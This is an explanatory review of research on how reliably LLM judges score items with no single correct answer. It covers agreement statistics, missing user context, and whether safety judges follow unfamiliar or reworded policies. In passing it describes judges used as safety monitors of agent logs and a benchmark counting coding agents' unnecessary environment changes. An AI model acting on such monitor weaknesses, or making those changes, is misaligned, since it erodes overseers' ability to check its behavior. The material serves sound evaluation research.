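# How reliable are LLM judges on items with no single correct answer?

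## How LLM judges score, and why some items have no single correct answer

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of another AI system, the target system. Judges do work that paid human raters used to do, such as marking benchmark answers, filtering content and checking whether an attempt to make a system misbehave has succeeded. They do it in volumes that people could hardly manage. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of research integrity, two judges each returned valid verdicts on more than 20,000 responses.

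Evaluations usually report the judge's verdicts as a single number, such as a pass rate. That number is easy to interpret if every output is either right or wrong. But for many outputs, informed people can disagree without any of them being mistaken, which makes it less clear what the judge should return or what it would mean for the judge to be accurate.

### What a judge receives and returns

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) divide each item into an output of the system being evaluated, instructions for rating that output, and a set of answer options. Suppose a shop accepts returns "in unused condition", and its AI agent refuses to refund a customer who has tried a pair of headphones once. The item consists of that refusal, an instruction to decide whether it follows the policy, and the options yes and no.

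The prompt can also include evaluation criteria and a reference answer (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*), as well as labeled examples and a rubric of written scoring instructions (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025). The judge returns a score, a label or a ranking, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one output on its own. A typical prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), has the judge consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and return a single integer from 0 to 100. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same question. The same paper's pairwise prompt has the judge answer A, B or tie, with a tie allowed only if the responses are "truly indistinguishable".

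An LLM judge's scores can contradict its direct comparisons of the same responses. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents responses that receive the lower score but win the direct comparison. It also documents cycles in the comparisons, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models picked winners when comparing pairs of responses, even though they scored the responses in each pair almost equally. The mean score gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale, and neither was statistically significant.

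*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that pairwise comparison is better conditioned than absolute scoring when the aim is to rank systems. With each pair shown in both orders, one judge reached a reliability coefficient of 0.93 on only 24 items. With a single order, the judge's position bias was 1.23 times as large as the median difference the evaluation was meant to detect. Many comparisons together can rank systems well, even though a single verdict on two nearly equal responses means very little.

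### Gold labels and agreement

Before relying on an LLM judge, evaluators normally compare it with people. Several people rate each item in a sample, and the evaluators combine those ratings into one gold label per item (often by majority vote) and count how often the judge returns the same label. For *SciIntBench*, three annotators independently labeled 1,000 responses with the rubric the judges had used. All three agreed on 88.3% of the responses, and the researchers compared each judge with the human consensus.

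The share of matching labels, or raw agreement, has a well-known weakness: two raters who both use one label most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose, again as an invention, that people and a judge label 100 refund refusals:

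| | Judge: follows policy | Judge: breaks policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: follows policy | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| People: breaks policy | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 91 of 100 items, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.91. Chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896, so kappa is 0.014 / 0.104, or about 0.13. If both sides had split their labels evenly, pₑ would be 0.5 and the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

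The low kappa is informative here because the judge caught only one of the six breaches. A judge that answered "follows policy" every time without reading anything would agree with the people on 94 items, three more than this judge, but its kappa would be zero.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any number of raters. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters, and it can account for ordered or numerical scales by counting small disagreements less than large ones.

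In safety evaluation, most outputs are harmless, so one label often dominates. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a judge read the logs of coding agents for unnecessary changes to the computing environment. For one agent framework, the judge flagged at most 0.5% of code-generation runs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave a response the same safety label after it was translated. On advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, one judge's labels overlapped 98.67% of the time across six languages, but alpha was 0.09. On the English versions, the labels of six judges overlapped 73.77% of the time, and alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

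A low coefficient does not always mean a bad judge, though. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and *AdversaBench* (2026) notes that it can appear even when raters agree in substance on the hard cases. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. When nearly all ratings fall in one category, a few items can change the coefficient a lot.

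Some statistics avoid this by changing the chance term. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports two of them alongside kappa: Gwet's AC1 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa that depends only on raw agreement. The adjusted kappa would be 0.82 for the refund table, which obscures the five missed breaches.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to all these coefficients because they measure consistency between two sources of labels, while the evaluator wants accuracy against the truth. Its preferred measure is the share of correct verdicts within each class, averaged across classes. For the refund table this gives 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from coin flips. Vishnubhotla and colleagues advise reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together. For two labels, it seems simplest to print the table as well.

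The objection in *Balanced Accuracy* holds if the gold label is the truth, but often the label is one of several ways to summarize what people thought. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Part of that drop occurs because matching any one of several people is easier than matching their majority, but it can only be this large if the experts often disagreed with each other.

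### Why an item can lack a single correct answer

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one rating of an item is reasonable under the instructions. This differs from disagreement between raters, because a single person may think both answers to the headphones item are defensible. A yes-or-no question gives that person no way to report this, so Guerdan and colleagues favor asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable.

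Sometimes the judge lacks a fact. The shop's policy might contain another clause about hygiene, or the agent might have seen a photograph of scratched ear pads that the judge didn't see. With that context, the item may well have a single correct answer.

In other cases the judge has all the facts, but the wording of the criterion or policy is ambiguous. "Unused" can mean never worn or free of signs of wear, so headphones that someone has tried once may pass on the second reading but not the first. More information about the headphones does not help, because somebody has to define the word. Even then, a judge might not apply the definition.

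Vague wording probably explains some of why LLM judges agree with humans more on some criteria than on others within one rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) evaluates replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.97 on the criterion "No Referral", but only 0.34 on "Embellishes", which seems to leave more to interpretation. If one label was much more common than the other on "Embellishes", that could also have lowered its kappa.

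People can also agree about the facts and the wording but disagree about which considerations matter most. If the instruction asked whether the refusal was fair, one rater might give more weight to the shop's loss on opened stock, and another to the customer's need to hear a product before keeping it. A definition of "fair" can settle the item for scoring, but only by favoring one rater's priorities over the other's.

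Lastly, several answers may be equally good. Suppose the agent had written two drafts refusing the refund, one offering an exchange and the other store credit. A judge that must pick the better draft can rely on little except taste. Similarly, in labeling tasks, a text may support more than one sound reading. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked native speakers of six languages to describe what Reddit comments implied, and found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible alternative interpretations rather than noise.

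*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers coded the causes in samples of the divergent pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, underspecified requests in 20% and 22%, and factual errors or other defects in the responses in 14% and 24%. The coding also required judgment, and the researchers' agreement with one another on the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6. LLM judges still named a winner where people were divided.

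Raters also disagree by mistake, because they get tired or misread instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarizes a taxonomy by Sandri and colleagues that lists sloppy annotation as a source of disagreement, alongside ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

Other items have a right answer that is hard to find. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge grades a student's mathematical solution against a reference answer and has to notice invalid steps and gaps in the argument. Two graders may differ over such a solution, but if one points to the faulty line, the other should concede. Graders have some room for interpretation in giving partial credit, but not in deciding whether a step is valid.

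The difference matters because a more capable judge should help with hard items but much less with indeterminate ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and provides some evidence for this. On JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, kappa for the same three models was 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the preference labels themselves setting the limit.

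### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if measuring the same thing again gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

Suppose 50 of 100 refund refusals follow the shop's policy and 50 break it, and a judge returns "follows policy" every time. All 100 verdicts are the same on a second run, so the judge is perfectly repeatable, but it is wrong on half of the items.

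An LLM judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in their study, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the response in position A half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points.

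In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They edited scientific claims and had human annotators confirm which edits made a claim stronger than its evidence supported. Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict in about one case in five.

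In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms to judges' prompts to test whether their scores stayed consistent, before comparing the judges with people. None of the seven models they tested was acceptably consistent on every criterion.

A judge can also apply a scoring rule correctly when the rule measures the wrong thing. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, re-examined an experiment on teams of AI agents. Letting the agents read one another's messages had seemed to raise the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's correct report that a teammate had the destination wrong. When Rodrigues counted only errors that an agent asserted as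 its own, the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The new labels also come from LLM judges, and humans have not yet checked them. But the same three judges largely reproduced the original effect when they counted mentions of errors, which suggests that the scoring rule caused it, not careless judging.

Judges are usually validated by their agreement with gold labels, but this evidence can be no better than the labels. In SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries, annotators rated the fluency of five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues report that later work validated judges against those ratings while using other definitions of fluency, or none, and other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Agreement is even weaker evidence on indeterminate items, because a judge that matches the gold label has only resolved the open question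 the way most raters did, and a judge that misses it may have given an answer those raters would also have accepted.

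## Items that leave out needed context

Someone asks a chatbot whether coffee is good for them, and the chatbot lists antioxidants and alertness as benefits. That answer suits most adults but could be bad advice for a person with high blood pressure. A judge given only the question and the reply has no way to determine whether the person has high blood pressure, but it must still return a score. In effect, it scores the reply for a default reader, and its output doesn't identify that reader.

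*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an answer's safety rating depends on the reader. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health and finance questions that anyone might ask. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients, some highly vulnerable because of debt, isolation or chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in a profile.

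The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, 5 or 6 for clients with few problems, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. The generic rating was therefore about right for clients with few problems but too high for the most vulnerable.

Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against experts. A judge that reads a list of hardships might also lower its score even if the advice is no worse for that person. Scores fell for all three models and both subjects, but the size of the drop, two points, is less certain. The researchers at least told the judge to think of a generic user, while ordinary prompts about helpfulness or accuracy don't specify a reader.

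### An early test of added context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when evaluators get the missing context. They started with 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare chatbots. GPT-4o labeled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some receiving more than one label.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each decided whether a query needed more context. If it did, they wrote follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. For the coffee query, a follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?" All three models agreed that 1,881 queries needed more context. For each, the researchers picked one model's follow-ups at random and kept those that all three models rated important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each follow-up so that the answers described a single consistent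 user. When people checked the follow-ups for 154 queries, majorities rated about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

The main experiment compared three pairs of similarly ranked models under three conditions:

- Neither the responding models nor the evaluators saw the context.
- Only the evaluators saw it, and they judged responses written without it.
- Both saw it.

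Evaluators picked the better response or a tie and explained why. Five LLM judges judged all the queries, and three people judged each of 100 queries per pair and condition. People who saw the context first had to mark which of the follow-up answers each response satisfied.

The table shows the percentage of queries that each model won by majority vote, in the order named. The rest were ties.

| Model pair | Evaluators | No context | Evaluators only | Both |
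|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| | LLM judges | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| | LLM judges | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| | LLM judges | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

The middle condition best isolates the effect of context on judging, because the evaluators saw the context but the responding models did not. In this condition, the LLM judges reversed their preference in two pairs and went from a tie between Claude and Llama to favoring Llama. People kept the same favorite in all three pairs. Their preferences reversed in two pairs only when the responding models also saw the context, which meant people were reading different responses. Those reversals may reflect how well each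 model adapted to the user more than any change in how people judged.

The human results also rest on small samples. GPT-4o's nine-point deficit without context comes to only seven queries.

When given context, the LLM judges called a tie on under 1% of queries, while people did so on 9% to 20%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people found two responses about equally good when both fit the context, whereas the judges magnified small differences in fit.

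Agreement among the judges rose by 8 to 11 percentage points when only the evaluators had context, and by 3 to 11 when the responding models had it too. Human agreement rose by 3 to 9 points across the two conditions, but only the largest gain was statistically significant.

Agreement here means the share of verdicts that match the majority on the same query, so even random verdicts would often agree. Five judges choosing at random between two responses would average 69%, and three people would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes called a tie. Without context, the judges' agreement was 64%, 68% and 73%, which is close to chance. With context, it was 75% to 81%. Human agreement was 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it, never far from chance. Context seems to have given the judges a shared basis for their verdicts, but the evidence that it did so for people is weak.

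People agreed more, at 77% to 83%, on pairs where one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. But the responses in those pairs differed visibly, and the evaluators had just counted how many follow-up answers each one satisfied.

The reasons evaluators gave for their choices also changed when they had context. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into surface reasons, such as style, tone and length, and content reasons, such as correctness and relevance. With context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 points. Some of that drop was probably automatic, because fitting the context counted as a content reason and only evaluators with context could easily give it. The explanations also may not describe what drove the choices.

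The study is two years old, and newer models have replaced all the ones in it. Later work supports its basic claim that context changes verdicts, but is less encouraging about how well judges use that context.

### Judges that receive context

A judge may have all the relevant documents and still ignore what they imply. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries with the source text they should rely on. The judge has to check, in order, whether a refusal to answer is justified, whether a response is faithful to the source, whether it is complete, and whether it is concise. The order is needed because the source text doesn't determine whether a more complete but less faithful answer is better.

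Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right response both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It correctly chose a real answer over a refusal in 96% of pairs where the source contained the answer, but correctly chose the refusal in only 48.4% of pairs where the source did not. Skywork-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored 82.4% and 11.2% on the same two kinds of pairs.

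Those judges often failed to penalize a confident answer that the source did not support. A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three. Telling the judges which single criterion to apply helped a little, especially with refusals and conciseness.

These results are from early 2025, but smaller models still struggle. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters on the same benchmark. In this study the models scored each response separately, so guessing would be right half the time, and most did only slightly better. Training one of the stronger models to prefer the more faithful response in pairs improved its results, especially on justified refusals, so at least some of the weakness seems to come from what judges learned to prefer. Neither study tested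 the strongest models of late 2026.

Sometimes the missing context is who the user is. Asking how to start a fire quickly is ordinary from a camper but worrying from someone with a record of arson. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents U-SafeBench, a benchmark that pairs 1,507 requests with users for whom a helpful answer would be unsafe. It also includes 429 harmless pairs, which assign some of those requests to a user with no risk factors. The benchmark uses 157 user profiles in total.

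Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content, rejected 5.8% of the unsafe pairs and 5.6% of the harmless ones. Information about who was asking made essentially no difference to its decisions. General-purpose chatbots varied widely, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the unsafe requests.

The LLM judge in U-SafeBench has the easy task of classifying whether the chatbot refused or complied, and it matched human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled responses. People and GPT-4o made the harder judgment, which requests are unsafe for which user profiles, when they built the dataset. One example in the paper treats helping a person with depression buy margarita ingredients as unsafe. Plenty of people would disagree, and a chatbot that helped while adding a word of caution would still fail.

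Extra context can also distort a score. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (August 2026), Guerra, Qu and Hu had an AI agent answer a factual question, read six other answers that were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split, and then answer again. Judges rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six other answers visible.

The researchers modeled the score that judge j gives to answer i as:

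μ = αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ) + γⱼdᵢ

Here θᵢ is the quality of the answer, βⱼ is the judge's strictness, and αⱼ is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge can see the other answers, and dᵢ is 1 if those are all correct, −1 if they are all wrong and 0 if they are split. A positive γⱼ therefore means the judge rates an answer higher when the others are all correct and lower when they are all wrong. Standard cutoffs then convert μ into a rating from 1 to 5.

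On questions about common misconceptions, γ was 0.64 for Mistral 7B, almost exactly zero for Qwen2.5 7B, and negative for the other four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. Those four judges may rate an answer higher when it appears next to wrong ones, although the study does not test that explanation. Letting the judge read a team's discussion could make the team look better or worse, depending on the judge.

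These questions had correct answers, so the other agents' opinions supplied no missing context. Seeing the correct answer helped the judges far more. Guerra and colleagues had four of the judges rate answers known to be right or wrong. The average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by 1.59 points when the judges didn't see the correct answer and by 3.30 points when they did.

### Correct answers that a judge marks wrong

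A reference answer helps a judge check facts, but it can also imply that an answer needs more detail than the question asked for. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with official answers from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o was given each question, the official answer and a model's answer, and judged whether the model's answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer".

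To test the judge, two of the researchers graded a set of answers that GPT-4o had also written. The two researchers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88. The table compares the human grades with the judge's, as percentages of all the answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

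The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers (a kappa of about 0.74), which most evaluators would accept. When they disagreed, the judge was almost always stricter. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Using the judge alone would lower the reported pass rate from 72% to 62%, and grading more answers would not remove the gap.

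Chae and colleagues give two rather different explanations for the rejections. One is that people accepted answers that were factually consistent but underspecified, while the judge required more detail. The other is that the judge penalized a model for including more than the brief official answer did.

Their example fits the second account. Someone asked whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could ever go without fire detectors. The official answer was that an exemption for places with outside airflow likely applied, and that the local fire station should be consulted. The model listed all the exemptions in the technical standard, including that one. People marked the list correct, but the judge marked it wrong.

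Both accounts depend on how much detail the person asking needed, which the judge could not determine. It apparently treated the official answer as having the right amount. The human graders also had the relevant legal texts, which the judge's prompt left out, so the judge had less information for checking the extra exemptions. Adding those texts to the prompt might fix some of the errors, but it would not establish whether a short answer or a full list is better for this person.

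### Whether added context changes the question

One objection to adding context is that it replaces the original question with an easier one. People often ask vague questions, and working out what they mean is part of answering them. If an evaluation spells everything out, it no longer tests that ability.

There is good evidence that the effect is large. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) took 653 questions with images from Korean online communities and rewrote each to state what it was about, keeping the same image. In one of the originals, a person had posted a photograph of a ceiling fitting and asked, in effect, "How do I remove this?" With the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6% and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%, which cut the gap between them from 27 points to 15.

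The objection applies most clearly to the condition in *Contextualized Evaluations* where the responding models saw the context. With about nine details attached, "Is coffee good for you?" becomes partly a test of following a checklist, which may be one reason the judges agreed more. When only the evaluators see the context, the question stays the same, but the scoring can become unfair because a model may lose points for not mentioning high blood pressure when it wasn't told about the condition.

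A common argument is that an evaluation that specifies no context still assumes one. Malaviya and colleagues tested which users GPT-4o's ordinary responses suit by having Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant they were to different kinds of users. The responses seemed to best suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. On a small sample, human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the income result is uncertain. A judge that makes the same assumptions about users may not notice anything missing from the responses.

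Evaluators also can't count on users to supply the missing context. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question, either those that users said they would mention or those that professionals considered most relevant. The safety ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user.

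Leaving out context does not seem neutral, but that doesn't make an invented context correct. A reasonable compromise is to leave the question as the user wrote it and have the judge score the response separately for several specified readers. For example, a response about coffee that only praises antioxidants will score well for one reader but badly for another who has high blood pressure. Adding a sentence about high blood pressure can make it score well for both, without the model having to guess who asked.

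## Items whose score depends on a policy

A judge may know every relevant fact about an item and still need a rule to score it by. In the headphones example, the rule is the shop's returns policy, and the judge has to decide whether the agent's refusal followed it. The judge may fail to apply the policy, for example by marking the refusal wrong because most shops would have paid the refund, even though the text says that the shop never takes back opened headphones. Even if the judge applies the policy faithfully, the text may support both verdicts, as "unused condition" does.

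The two failures look the same in a validation study, because the evaluator sees only a verdict that doesn't match the gold label. A better judge or prompt can fix the first, but the second needs a change to the policy.

### Judges given an unfamiliar policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges for the first failure. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were trained specifically to classify safety. Each judge read a safety policy and a request a user might send to a chatbot, then answered "safe" or "unsafe".

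The researchers split this judgment into two steps. The judge first works out what the request is about and how serious it is, and then applies what the policy says about that combination. In symbols, a request x has a representation z = (κ, σ), where κ is a safety category, such as self-harm or misinformation, and σ is a level of severity. A policy s assigns a label to every representation, so the correct label is y = μₛ(z). The verdict of judge j is:

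fⱼ(x | s) = gⱼ(hⱼ(x), s)

Here hⱼ is the judge's understanding of the request and gⱼ is its application of the policy. For example, a neutral statement that women have historically faced discrimination belongs to the category "violence and hate", but at low severity. It is safe under the base policy, which counts only high-severity content as unsafe. If the policy counted any mention of the category as unsafe, the label would change to unsafe even though the statement's meaning stayed the same.

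Each step has its own measure. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt also explains something in the request (cᵢ):

Sensⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{fⱼ(xᵢ + cᵢ | s) ≠ fⱼ(xᵢ | s)}

Steerability is the share that change when a different policy, s′, replaces the original:

Steerⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{fⱼ(xᵢ | s′) ≠ fⱼ(xᵢ | s)}

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Neither measure records whether the new verdict is correct, so a judge that changed its verdicts at random would score high on both. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 on steerability, because many requests get the same label under both policies. For these reasons, Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels.

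To test the first step, they built NovelPrompts, a set of 194 English requests that contain slang or refer to events from after July 2024, close to when many judges' training data ends. Human annotators labeled 61 of the requests unsafe and 133 safe, and wrote a short explanation of each new term. Adding the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. GPT-OSS's score rose by 0.09, while Qwen3's fell slightly. Explanations from other requests had little effect, so the judges seem to have used the content of the explanations rather than just reacting to extra text.

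A second dataset, MultilingualPrompts, has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which need local knowledge. Explanations did not consistently help the judges on this dataset, probably because most of them already knew the terms. The judges changed about twice as many verdicts on NovelPrompts as on MultilingualPrompts. On both datasets, they changed more verdicts when a request contained rare words.

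Judges kept over 70% of their verdicts on MultilingualPrompts whatever explanation they received. Alloula and colleagues find this surprising, but the explanations in this experiment never change the correct label, so a judge that was right without one should keep its verdict. The evidence on the first step is fairly encouraging, since judges can often use a fact they lacked.

The second step went much worse. Including the base policy in the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02 on any dataset, probably because this policy resembles the ones that developers train their models on, so the judges reach much the same verdicts without it. High agreement with human labels under a conventional policy is therefore poor evidence that a judge has applied the policy.

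The researchers then tried two less conventional policies. Under one, all self-harm content was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, any mention of a safety category was unsafe, even a question about where to find self-harm resources. The judges needed to change over 15% of their verdicts to follow these policies on MultilingualPrompts, but they changed about 5% on average, and accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

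Part of the trouble may be the word "unsafe". When the researchers removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. The table shows balanced accuracy on MultilingualPrompts, in percent (guessing would score 50), for verdicts on the requests alone and on chatbots' replies to them.

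| Policy | Requests: safe/unsafe | Requests: class 1/2 | Replies: safe/unsafe | Replies: class 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 67.2 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.8 |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Any mention unsafe | 54.1 | 55.9 | 68.4 | 49.4 |

With the first unconventional policy, the new labels fully restored accuracy on requests. With the stricter policy, they barely helped on requests, and accuracy on replies fell by 19 points to the level of guessing. Accuracy did not always improve when more verdicts changed. On the other two datasets, the class labels did better in five of six comparisons, by roughly 2 to 7 points.

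The two prompts differ in layout as well as in labels. The safety prompt defines severity levels and marks which are unsafe, while the class prompt lists, topic by topic, what belongs in each class. The clearer layout may account for some of the gain. The two prompts did about equally well with the base policy, which counts against that explanation, but layout could matter more when the rule is unfamiliar.

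A further test shows that judges can follow a strange rule if it does not conflict with what they learned in training. Most judges scored above 95% on a set of replies about sports and other topics when told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. The same rule makes every request in MultilingualPrompts safe, because none mentions sport. Most judges applied the rule here too, but the Claude models, the small model Tiny Aya and Nemotron, one of the safety-trained judges, got more than 15% of the requests wrong.

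Developers may want this resistance in a filter that attackers will try to manipulate. In an evaluation, however, it makes the score partly reflect the developer's idea of safety instead of the evaluator's. Judges that resisted one unconventional policy tended to resist the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with agreement with human labels, although with 13 judges only a strong correlation would have been significant. An evaluator who picks a judge for its accuracy on a standard benchmark learns little about whether it will follow a different policy.

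### Strict policies, lenient policies and rewordings

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found much larger effects. Their four main judges, all small and cheap models, read logs of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had behaved safely. The researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe.

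This is consistent with the results of Alloula and colleagues. Under a more lenient policy, the judge looks for the same things but objects less readily, whereas under the unconventional policies, things the judge learned to reject count as safe, or the reverse. The items also differ. People label half the logs in Weng and colleagues' main sample differently under a strict and a lenient standard, compared with only about 10% of the logs in the benchmark they came from. If the subset for this test kept the sample's balance, a judge that followed the policy perfectly would change about half its verdicts, which would mean that some judges changed too few and others too many.

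Weng and colleagues also tested the opposite requirement, that verdicts should stay the same when a policy changes only in wording. They rephrased sentences, swapped in synonyms and moved exceptions out of individual rules into a section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite meant the same as the original. The measure subtracts the noise of an identical rerun:

Δ = P(verdict changes after a rewrite) − P(verdict changes on a rerun)

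Both tests are needed, because a judge that ignored the policy would score perfectly on rewordings but fail when the policy changed from strict to lenient. Rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four judges. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no changes beyond the noise.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". Their figures hardly support this, since 32% is well over three times 9.1%. Even so, if two evaluators word the same policy differently, several percent of the verdicts may differ for that reason alone.

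Alloula and colleagues also reworded their prompts and found that most judges' accuracy stayed constant. Both findings can be true, because accuracy doesn't change if a rewording corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

### Violations that judges miss

Even a conventional policy can be hard to apply if it is long. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, tested this with 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, insurers and healthcare providers. To plant a violation, they replaced one of the agent's guidelines with one that contradicted it, let the agent follow the replacement, and gave the judge the original. If the original allowed at most three options, for instance, an instruction to offer two would not count as a contradiction, because offering two satisfies the original.

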